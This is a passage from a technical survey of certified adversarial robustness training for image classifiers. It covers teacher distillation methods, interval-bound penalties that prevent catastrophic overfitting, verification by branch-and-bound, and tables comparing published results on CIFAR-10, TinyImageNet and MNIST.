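The comparison slightly favours CC-Dist. De Palma trained several teachers with different schedules and ℓ1 penalties and kept the one whose student did best on the evaluation images. CC-IBP has no teacher to choose, so it had fewer chances to benefit from such selection. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist also used a larger α than CC-IBP (0.005 versus 0.003). With α = 0.003, CC-Dist still reached 44.08% clean and 27.40% certified accuracy, so the change in α does not explain the gains.

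De Palma also varied the method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one run per version:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Student features from the attacked image only | 81.74% | 64.22% |
| Student features from the clean image only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Full IBP intervals for the features | 79.84% | 63.93% |
| Teacher features from the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
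| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Logit differences instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| No teacher | 79.51% | 63.50% |

The first three versions are too close to rank from single runs, so the interval part of the feature loss seems to matter little at small radii, where α is near 0.01. A simple squared distance may be enough there. At 8/255, where α is 0.5, using the full IBP intervals worked better.

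De Palma applied the same idea to three other losses. MTL-Dist keeps the feature loss and replaces CC-IBP with MTL-IBP. SABR-Dist computes the feature intervals over SABR's small box. IBP-R-Dist matches only the features at the attacked input and uses interval bounds only in IBP-R's penalty on undecided ReLUs. Adding a teacher improved all three base methods in experiments with four runs each, so the gain does not depend on CC-IBP.

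A more accurate and robust teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a larger teacher than CNN7, a PreActResNet18, which is a variant of the 18-layer ResNet. It had higher clean accuracy than the CNN7 teacher (50.90% compared with 47.18%) and was more robust under a 40-step PGD attack. But its student reached only 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy, about a point lower on both than the CNN7 teacher's student. The PreActResNet18 teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so architecture may not be the reason.

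*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) offers an explanation for similar failures in adversarial training without certification. The student gained more robustness from the teacher when many of the attacks computed on the student also fooled the teacher. Nobody has established whether this holds for certified students.

### AD-CERT: matching probabilities under attack

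In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Let p_i be the teacher's probability for class i on the clean image, and q_i the student's probability for the same class on the attacked image. The AD-CERT loss is

(1 − α) · Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i) + α · IBP loss

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Apart from a constant, it equals the cross-entropy at the attacked image with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label.

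These soft targets imply a finite margin between classes. A network's probabilities determine its logit differences, because f_i − f_j = log(q_i / q_j). The divergence is smallest when q equals p, so the best difference is log(p_i / p_j), and widening the margin beyond that raises the loss. If the teacher assigns 90% to the correct class, 9% to a second class and 1% to a third, the student's correct logit should be log 10 ≈ 2.3 above the second and log 90 ≈ 4.5 above the third.

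An ordinary label sets no finite target for the logit differences, because the cross-entropy log(1 + Σ e^(−z_i)) keeps falling as they grow and never reaches zero. AD-CERT's IBP loss still uses ordinary labels, but adding it moves the teacher's target without removing it. With two classes, exact bounds and a teacher that is 90% sure of the correct class, the best logit difference is log 9 ≈ 2.2 at α = 0 and log 19 ≈ 2.9 at α = 0.5.

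A finite target could help verification because a network can increase its margins by increasing its weights, which also widens the IBP intervals. The closest test compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP, which has the same form but uses ordinary labels. In three runs of each method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 35.78% ± 0.15 for AD-CERT and 35.05% ± 0.90 for MTL-IBP. The difference is smaller than the spread of the MTL-IBP runs, and it could come from other information in the teacher's probabilities rather than from the finite target.

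Replacing the label means that the divergence is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss from the previous section.

The attack in the first term strongly affects the student's robustness. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP loss and trained students to match robust teachers on clean images only. These students' accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72% at 2/255 and 0.52% at 8/255, compared with 72.41% and 42.48% for the teachers. Students that matched the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62% and 41.64%. Goldblum and colleagues had found that a student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness from clean images alone, so whether clean images are enough apparently depends on the setting. CC-Dist can match clean features without this problem because its CC-IBP loss already includes an attack.

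Like CC-Dist students, AD-CERT students lose the most clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the teacher had 73.55% and the student 53.69%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student had slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack than its teacher (94.64% compared with 93.83%).

### Comparing the two methods

Melis and colleagues trained both methods in CTBENCH, the software library by Mao and colleagues, with the same teacher, hyperparameters and verifier. The last column gives results from De Palma's own code.

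| Benchmark | AD-CERT: clean / certified | CC-Dist: clean / certified | CC-Dist in De Palma's code: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.40 points higher than CC-Dist's under the shared setup, but only 0.60 points higher than De Palma's result for CC-Dist. The two CC-Dist networks have similar clean accuracy and similar accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% and 70.71%). The main difference is that the network from the shared setup is harder to verify.

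The values of α and the ℓ1 penalty cannot explain this, because they were the same at 2/255. Melis and colleagues consider the teacher the main remaining difference. The two teachers were about equally accurate, but De Palma had chosen a teacher for its effect on a CC-Dist student, while the shared setup used a ready-made PGD network from CTBENCH.

Melis and colleagues tested the effect of the teacher only at 8/255. Replacing a PGD teacher trained with CTBENCH's long schedule with one trained with De Palma's 30-epoch schedule raised the certified accuracy of CC-Dist from 33.75% to 34.81% and that of AD-CERT from 35.21% to 35.61%. CC-Dist depends more on the teacher than AD-CERT does, but even with the better teacher it stayed below De Palma's 35.52%. The teacher may have a larger effect at 2/255, or other differences may contribute. The two codebases handle batch normalisation differently,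 CTBENCH averages the weights over training for these methods, and the verifiers have different time limits.

The shared hyperparameters came from AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Mao and colleagues found that the advantages of recent certified training methods shrink considerably when the older methods are tuned equally well, so there is good reason to distrust the 5.40-point gap. AD-CERT probably certifies somewhat more images at 2/255, with clean accuracy about two points lower. A fair ranking would require tuning α and the teacher separately for each method and comparing certified accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

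### Attacks, extra cost and when to use a teacher

Both methods use the same number of attack steps as CC-IBP, which is eight on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and one elsewhere. AD-CERT differs only on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where it uses ten.

During student training, both methods add only a forward pass through the teacher for each batch. Training the teacher and verifying the student take more time. De Palma measured the training times below on one graphics card and estimated the verification times from 500 images.

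| Benchmark | Training: CC-IBP | Training: CC-Dist student | Training: teacher | Verification: CC-IBP | Verification: CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.4 h | 4.5 h | 0.6 h | 20 h | 30 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 h | 4.6 h | 0.6 h | 1.7 h | 3.0 h |
| TinyImageNet | 14.6 h | 15.1 h | 9.6 h | 45 h | 77 h |
| ImageNet64 | 86 h | 90 h | 30 h | 217 h | 336 h |

Training the teacher adds about 17% to total training time on CIFAR-10, 70% on TinyImageNet and 39% on ImageNet64. Trying several teachers, as De Palma did, multiplies this added time.

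A teacher is worth training at small radii when branch-and-bound will verify the result and one or two points of accuracy matter. It makes sense to tune α and the ℓ1 penalty without a teacher first, since this takes less work than adding a network and can bring larger gains. A CNN7 teacher trained with PGD for 30 epochs is then a low-compute starting point on CIFAR-10. CC-Dist is the better choice for clean accuracy and AD-CERT for certified accuracy. At 8/255, the small gains in certified accuracy make a teacher hard to justify unless a suitable PGD-trained network already exists.

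## Using interval bounds to keep single-step adversarial training from failing

Interval bounds can also help when nobody needs a certificate. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues add the bounds to single-step adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. They judge the networks mainly by accuracy under AutoAttack.

Their reasoning starts from the link between catastrophic overfitting and a loss of local linearity. They expect a locally linear network to have narrower interval bounds, so training that keeps the bounds narrow might also keep the network robust. As evidence, they measured the IBP loss of CNN7 networks after ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

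| Training attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,910,000 | 2,930,000 | 3,310,000 |
| 5-step PGD | 1,720,000 | 1,010,000 | 213,000 |
| 10-step PGD | 979,000 | 357,000 | 26,000 |

More attack steps gave a lower IBP loss at every radius. As the radius grew, the loss fell with PGD but rose with N-FGSM, which collapsed at the larger radii. Mao and colleagues add that certified networks have a less fragmented loss surface, which fits the hypothesis.

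This is only a correlation, and local linearity does not guarantee narrow bounds. Even a perfectly linear network can have very loose bounds, because IBP ignores cancellation between paths. The converse is easier to defend, because narrow bounds mean the output can hardly change anywhere in the box, including at the points that a single attack step skips.

The one-input network from the section on FGSM shows the effect. The bent network z(δ) = 0.3 − 4δ + 16·ReLU(δ − 0.1), with |δ| ≤ 0.2, has an FGSM loss of 0.29, although it misclassifies the input at δ = 0.1, halfway along the step. The robust network z(δ) = 0.3 − δ has a higher FGSM loss, 0.64. IBP gives the bent network a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, while the robust network's loss stays at 0.64. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight α on the IBP loss, so the robust network has the lower loss once α exceeds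 about 0.52. Real networks need a much smaller α because their IBP losses are much larger.

### ForwAbs: a penalty on the width alone

IBP's extra computation is noticeable compared with that of a single-step attack, so De Palma and colleagues propose a simpler penalty called ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value".

In IBP, an affine layer multiplies the interval widths by |W|, and a ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it. Leaving out the ReLUs therefore gives an upper bound on the IBP widths:

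w_1 = 2ε · |W_1| **1**

w_k = |W_k| w_(k−1) for each later layer k

The training loss is

adversarial loss + λ · (sum of the entries of w_n)

where n is the last layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-input network at ε = 0.2, both input intervals are 0.4 wide, so both hidden units receive intervals of width 0.8. The logit difference z = 1.5·a2 − a1 − 0.5 then gets a width of 1.5·0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0. The IBP width is 1.8, because the first ReLU cuts off the part of its input below zero. The true range of z, from 0.2 to 1.4, is only 1.2 wide. (The published formula adds up the widths of the logits instead of the logit differences, which gives 2.8 here, compared with 2.6 for IBP.)

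The formula depends on the images only through the batch statistics in BatchNorm, so one calculation can serve a whole batch. However, the penalty includes ReLUs that are off for every image. It also ignores the interval centres, so it does nothing to move the correct class ahead of the others.

The widths multiply from layer to layer, so λ has to be tiny in deep networks. The tuned values were on the order of 10^−24 for an 18-layer network and 10^−10 for CNN7.

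Simpler weight penalties do not have the same effect. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss to about the level MTL-IBP reached, while strong ℓ1 regularisation did not. ℓ1 adds up the absolute weights, whereas ForwAbs multiplies them along every path through the network, as IBP does. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports similar failures. Networks with an ℓ2 penalty lost their robustness late in training, and clipping the weights only partly prevented the collapse.

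### The earlier SingleProp

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, had already looked for a substitute for IBP that needs less computation. Their method treats the interval of each neuron as its clean value plus or minus a half-width v, so only v needs an additional forward pass. An affine layer multiplies the half-widths by |W|. For a ReLU with clean input value c and half-width v, the version that approximates IBP uses

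- v if the whole interval is positive
- 0 if the whole interval is negative
- (c + v)/2 if the interval contains zero

In the two-input network, the first ReLU has c = 0.2 and v = 0.4, so its output half-width is 0.3. The second ReLU is always on, so its half-width stays at 0.4. The half-width of z is then 0.3 + 1.5·0.4 = 0.9, the same as IBP's. But SingleProp centres the interval on the clean value 0.8, so its range is −0.1 to 1.7, whereas IBP's is −0.2 to 1.6. Because the centre is approximate, SingleProp's range is not a guaranteed bound, and the finished network still needs to be checked with a sound verifier.

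| Method | Extra forward passes | Depends on the image | Width of z in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | yes | 1.8 |
| SingleProp | 1 | yes | 1.8 |
| ForwAbs | 1, shared by the batch | only through BatchNorm | 2.0 |

SingleProp aims at certified accuracy and adds its penalty to the clean loss, without an attack. Boopathy and colleagues measured epochs 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as with IBP, but certified accuracy at the training radius was 1.5 to 3.7 points lower. On the largest CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it was 21.94% with SingleProp and 25.68% with IBP. ForwAbs relies on the attack for robustness and only has to keep the bounds from growing, so the approximation matters less.

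### Why Exp-IBP is easier to tune on deep networks

Most research on single-step training uses PreActResNet18, which is much deeper than CNN7. De Palma and colleagues measured an average IBP loss of 2.2·10^16 for PreActResNet18 before training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. The average was 870,000 for CNN7 and 11,000 for CNN5, a version of CNN7 with two fewer layers.

In MTL-IBP's weighted sum, an IBP loss of 10^16 swamps the attack unless α is extremely small. But then the IBP term becomes negligible long before the bounds are tight. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, so reducing the IBP loss by 1% reduces the combined loss by about α percent, whatever its size. The following table shows the combined losses for an adversarial loss of 2:

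| IBP loss | MTL-IBP, α = 10^−16 | MTL-IBP, α = 0.001 | Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.00 | 10^13 | 74.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,002 | 7.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.35 |

With the smaller α, the MTL-IBP loss is practically the same whether the IBP loss is a million or ten, and with the larger α, it explodes at the start. The Exp-IBP loss stays manageable and keeps falling as the bounds tighten.

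De Palma and colleagues confirmed the difference by training PreActResNet18 with both losses, each tuned for IBP-certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Exp-IBP's certified accuracy reached almost 20%, and its training IBP loss fell from over 10^17 in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was close to zero. Gradually raising α and the radius of the bounds over 25 epochs reduced its IBP loss on held-out images from 44.50 to 9.89, which was still too high. CC-IBP and SABR had the same difficulty, and pure IBP training failed numerically. On shallow networks, where the bounds start out much smaller, all these mixtures behave similarly.

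### Preventing the collapse

The main experiments trained PreActResNet18 for 30 epochs. With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks dropped to nearly zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was zero by epoch 3. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. All three methods also worked with SoftPlus, a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

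De Palma and colleagues tried several coefficients on the test images and plotted the smallest that worked, so these runs show that the failure can be prevented, but not how reliably. Exp-IBP succeeded only when it made the bounds very tight. This left it less robust than the other two methods at 8/255, but it was the most robust of the three at 24/255.

N-FGSM is a more realistic starting point because its noise already prevents the collapse at moderate radii. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack.

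| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | 5-step PGD | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN7 | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| CNN5 | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

MTL-IBP, tested only on PreActResNet18, also scored higher than five-step PGD. However, the leads on that network are weak evidence because the standard deviations were 1.30 points for Exp-IBP and 0.96 for five-step PGD. On CNN5, Exp-IBP's lead was much larger than the spread between runs, and Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD. N-FGSM did not collapse on CNN5 at this radius, yet Exp-IBP was clearly more robust, so preventing collapse cannot be the only benefit of Exp-IBP.

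All these accuracies are low. A constant prediction would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and these methods are only a few points better than that.

An epoch with MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP took slightly less time than one with five-step PGD, and ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD. ForwAbs took barely longer than N-FGSM alone, so ForwAbs is the natural first choice when computing time is the main constraint.

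### Where the bounds cost accuracy

The coefficients in these experiments were tuned for 24/255 and then used at every radius. On PreActResNet18, this greatly reduced robustness at 12/255, where N-FGSM needs little help. Tuning separately for each radius avoids most of this loss, since a coefficient of zero gives N-FGSM.

On CIFAR-100, all three methods prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above, but average robustness fell considerably at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, N-FGSM never collapsed. ForwAbs gave small but consistent improvements, Exp-IBP gave almost none, and MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. The tuned α for MTL-IBP was 2.75·10^−15, and De Palma and colleagues dropped the method from their later experiments because it was so sensitive.

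They also tested a version of ELLE, which penalizes nonlinearity. On CIFAR-10, the interval methods matched or beat it under AutoAttack at radii of 20/255 and above. On CIFAR-100, ELLE was much better at every radius. ELLE did not collapse in any of these settings, although it was highly unstable in the benchmark by Pan and Yao.

Early stopping is an alternative. On 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images at 20/255, choosing the best N-FGSM checkpoint with a 50-step attack gave 12.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. The final Exp-IBP and ForwAbs networks reached 15.88% and 14.22% without checkpoint selection. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, however, the selected N-FGSM checkpoint reached 4.34%, compared with 3.74% for Exp-IBP and 4.14% for ForwAbs.

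Tuning ForwAbs can require a search over many orders of magnitude. On CNN5, De Palma and colleagues first settled on a coefficient of about 10, which gave the network high IBP-certified accuracy but poor accuracy under attack. They later found that 10^−8 worked far better. On PreActResNet18, training with a coefficient tuned on one random seed showed signs of collapse on a different split of the data, and they had to increase the coefficient a hundredfold. It is therefore sensible to test a coefficient with at least several seeds at the intended radius.

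### When pure IBP beats ten-step PGD

Longer training helps the interval methods on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs, increased the radius during the first half, and tuned most coefficients separately for each setting. The table gives the mean AutoAttack accuracy over five runs, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
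|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43% (39.37%) | 21.72% (31.65%) | 16.73% (23.51%) | 3.78% (7.29%) |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% (76.30%) | 20.72% (31.30%) | 14.79% (23.03%) | 3.25% (6.85%) |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% (74.26%) | 17.61% (46.54%) | 14.39% (30.15%) | 4.31% (16.85%) |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% (77.28%) | 7.13% (62.38%) | 0.23% (57.46%) | 0.02% (29.07%) |
| 5-step PGD | 37.32% (79.81%) | 18.19% (64.07%) | 11.47% (49.31%) | 5.52% (28.53%) |
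| 10-step PGD | 40.14% (77.07%) | 21.13% (58.44%) | 15.14% (39.99%) | 6.15% (23.56%) |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, pure IBP training beat ten-step PGD by 1.59 points, took less training time and used no attack. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap there, though they do at 16/255, where the difference was 0.59 points. IBP could also certify nearly every image that withstood the attack, 16.56% of the test set at 24/255.

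Clean accuracy was 16 points lower than with ten-step PGD at 24/255 and 27 points lower at 16/255. Someone who expects mostly unaltered images would hardly accept that loss for an extra point or two of robustness. The coefficients were chosen for AutoAttack accuracy alone, so other choices could give a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In the shorter runs on PreActResNet18 at 20/255, a small coefficient prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 with little loss of clean accuracy.

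A stronger attack can also help. Exp-IBP reached 16.45% at 24/255 with five-step PGD, compared with 14.79% with N-FGSM. At 8/255, the best α for Exp-IBP was only 0.005 and IBP certified none of the images, so a slight restriction on the bounds was enough. On CIFAR-100, PGD remained clearly better. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes worsens the tradeoff between certified and empirical robustness.

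### Does certified training reduce empirical robustness?

Researchers usually assume that it does, because the best certified networks withstand fewer attacks than the best adversarially trained ones. De Palma and colleagues tested this on the standard certified training benchmarks by training CNN7 on the single-step attack alone and comparing it with published networks trained on combined losses. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

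| Benchmark | Single-step attack alone, mean of 5 runs | Best published network with a combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 83.84% | 98.48% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.00% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46% | 69.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00% | 36.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92% | 28.46% |

Without interval bounds, single-step adversarial training collapsed in every run on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the bounds must have prevented a collapse in the published networks at those settings. At 2/255, training did not collapse without the bounds, and the combined loss lowered robustness by about five points, even though the published network was trained with a stronger attack.

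Some earlier papers found certified training more robust than PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they used weak baselines. In CTBENCH, SABR reached 36.11%, MTL-IBP 36.02% and PGD 35.93%. De Palma and colleagues got 37.76% from N-FGSM and 40.14% from ten-step PGD on the same kind of network. They used weight decay, the usual regulariser in adversarial training, instead of the ℓ1 penalty that CTBENCH applied to its baselines.

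The usual assumption therefore holds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and below when the alternative is well-tuned PGD, and for CIFAR-100. It fails on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 with a shallow network and a long schedule. Tuning for certificates also causes part of the drop in accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the best published combined-loss network, with α = 0.5, had 36.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Exp-IBP tuned to resist attacks averaged 38.44%.

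Work from 2025 and 2026 has hardly tested these findings. Neither the benchmark by Pan and Yao nor the later paper by Pan includes a method that uses interval bounds, and both use only a radius of 8/255, where the bounds help least. Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP thoroughly, but for clean and certified accuracy rather than accuracy under attack.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) comes closer, combining adversarial training with linearity grafting, which replaces some of a network's nonlinear activations with linear functions. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, this method had higher clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy than IBP training, but it was less robust than MTL-IBP. The result supports the idea that making a network more linear can improve both empirical and certified robustness. The paper does not test catastrophic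 overfitting at large radii, where the evidence for interval bounds still comes from the experiments by De Palma and colleagues.

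## Certifying the trained network and comparing results

Certified accuracy requires a separate proof for every test image. Some proofs take one pass of interval arithmetic, while others are unfinished after half an hour. Verifiers therefore run fast checks first and run slow ones only on the images that the fast checks leave undecided.

### From fast checks to slow ones

A typical procedure has four steps:

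1. Attack the image. If the network misclassifies the original or any input the attack finds in the box, the image is not robust and needs no further work.
2. Compute the IBP lower bound on every logit difference. If all the bounds are positive, this proves robustness.
3. Try again with CROWN, which works backwards from each logit difference and replaces undecided ReLUs with straight lines.
4. Run branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting until every case has a positive bound, it finds a misclassified input, or time runs out.

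Of these steps, only branch-and-bound can both prove and disprove robustness, and with unlimited time it decides every image.

Full CROWN is too slow for training large networks, but verifiers can use it because certification requires the calculation only once per image. Its bounds can still be looser than IBP's on some networks, so De Palma and colleagues run both before using branch-and-bound.

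### Verifying the two-input network

The two-input network has the logit difference z = 1.5·a2 − a1 − 0.5, with a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). At the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.2, the attack returns (0.4, 0.2). It fails because z is still positive there, at 0.2. The IBP lower bound on z is −0.2, so the network's robustness at this input remains undecided.

CROWN replaces a1 with the line 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15, as CROWN-IBP did, so its lower bound is again 0.1, which certifies the box. The bound is 0.1 below the true minimum because the line gives a1 = 0.3 at (0.4, 0.2), where the true value is 0.2.

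Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the first ReLU, the only undecided one:

- On: x1 ≥ x2 and a1 = x1 − x2, so z = 0.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.5. The minimum over the box is 0.2.
- Off: x1 ≤ x2 and a1 = 0, so z = 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5. The minimum over the box is 0.4.

The smaller value, 0.2, is a lower bound for the whole box. The attack found an input that attains this value, so the bound is exact.

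The value for the "off" case is still too low, because z reaches it at (0.4, 0.2), which violates the case's condition x1 ≤ x2. β-CROWN, the bounding method in many current verifiers, uses this condition. For any multiplier m ≥ 0, z + m·(x1 − x2) is no larger than z wherever the condition holds, so its minimum over the box is also a valid lower bound. With m = 1.5, the expression becomes 3·x1 − 0.5, and the bound rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the exact minimum for this case. In a large network, β-CROWN searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent.

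At larger radii, different steps decide the same example:

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z at the attacked input | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| IBP lower bound | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.7 |
| CROWN lower bound | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Lower bound after splitting | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Deciding step | CROWN | branch-and-bound | attack |

### Branch-and-bound on real networks

One split is enough here, but a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them because a case with a positive bound needs no further splitting.

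The verifier of De Palma and colleagues saves time in several ways. Before the first split, it tightens the intervals of the undecided ReLUs with five steps of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines. It then gives priority to splitting ReLUs with a large |l|·u, the quantity that IBP-R penalises in training, because the straight lines bound these ReLUs most loosely. The input that minimises the linear bound in each case may be one that the network misclassifies, so the verifier tests these inputs and uses some of them as starting points for a 500-step attack.

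For the published MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, branch-and-bound raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that it also takes longer at the smaller radius, averaging 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 and 12 seconds at 8/255. It averaged 7 seconds for networks trained with IBP at 2/255.

### What a timeout means

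An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time before reaching a result, so a longer time limit or a better verifier can raise certified accuracy without changing the network.

The number of undecided images depends on the training method. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues used the verifier MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, it certified their MTL-IBP network on 64.41% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and attacks failed on 67.69%, leaving 3.28% undecided. For the IBP-trained network, the undecided share was 0.11%.

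Verifiers and time limits also differ between papers. De Palma and colleagues gave the OVAL verifier 1,800 seconds per image, while a paper by De Palma alone gave it 600. Kaulen and colleagues used αβ-CROWN with 1,000 seconds. Differences of a few tenths of a point between papers may come from the verifier.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one network, one input and one box, so retraining or compressing the network afterwards invalidates the proof.

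A certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 test images also estimates certified accuracy on new images from the same source, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. A verifier can check a new image directly, but without a label it can only prove that the prediction stays the same under the allowed perturbations, not that it is correct.

The guarantee also depends on the radius and shape of the box. A proof at 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255 to a single colour value. The box contains every perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most ε, but a longer one concentrated in a few pixels can fall outside it, as can a sticker that replaces part of the image. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

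Certified training can still help with changes that the certificate does not cover. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on digits reduced to their edges, for example, but failed on digits with altered brightness.

### Published results

The next table gives clean and certified accuracy for the main methods. All networks are CNN7 except SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and three co-authors introduced in 2022.

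| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues, 2024 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues, 2024 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues, 2024 | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues, 2024 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
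| CC-Dist | De Palma, 2026 | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 2022 results, quoted by De Palma and colleagues | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

(The AD-CERT figures are from the paper's main comparison and differ slightly from those in its direct comparison with CC-Dist.)

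SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 4.55 points above AD-CERT. It is 1-Lipschitz by design, meaning no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. Each logit can therefore change by at most ε, and the difference between two logits by at most 2ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε on the original image, the network is robust throughout the box. Checking this takes a single pass through the network, without IBP or branch-and-bound.

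SortNet does much worse at the smaller radii, where it certifies about as many images as plain IBP training. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. The results fit this idea but do not prove it, because they compare only the networks that current training methods produce. Progress with ReLU networks at this radius has been slow. The best IBP run of Shi and colleagues certified 34.97% in 2021, and five years later AD-CERT raised this by less than one percentage point.

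The small differences on MNIST come from very few images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks could be certified on each test image at ε = 0.3. All six could be certified on 9,180 of the 10,000 images and none on 452, so the choice of method affected only the other 368. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have been certified on about 6,816 images, and every image would have had at least one certified network. Some images are therefore apparently hard for every method.

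### Retuning the older methods

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because new papers usually compared their tuned method with older published figures. They retrained networks with the main methods in one library, using corrected batch normalisation, and certified them all with the same verifier. They also raised the ℓ1 penalty until accuracy on training and validation images roughly matched, because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

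After retuning, almost every method improved, and the newer methods lost most of their lead over IBP at large radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the results in the original papers implied that the best new method's verified error was about 8% lower than IBP's. After retuning, the difference was about 2.5%.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that CTBENCH's comparison is still incomplete because it tuned each method for certified accuracy and reported a single network for each. One network may have better clean accuracy and another better certified accuracy, so the ranking of methods depends on which networks are reported. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare the methods' whole trade-off curves between the two accuracies. A network is on the curve if no other network from the search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

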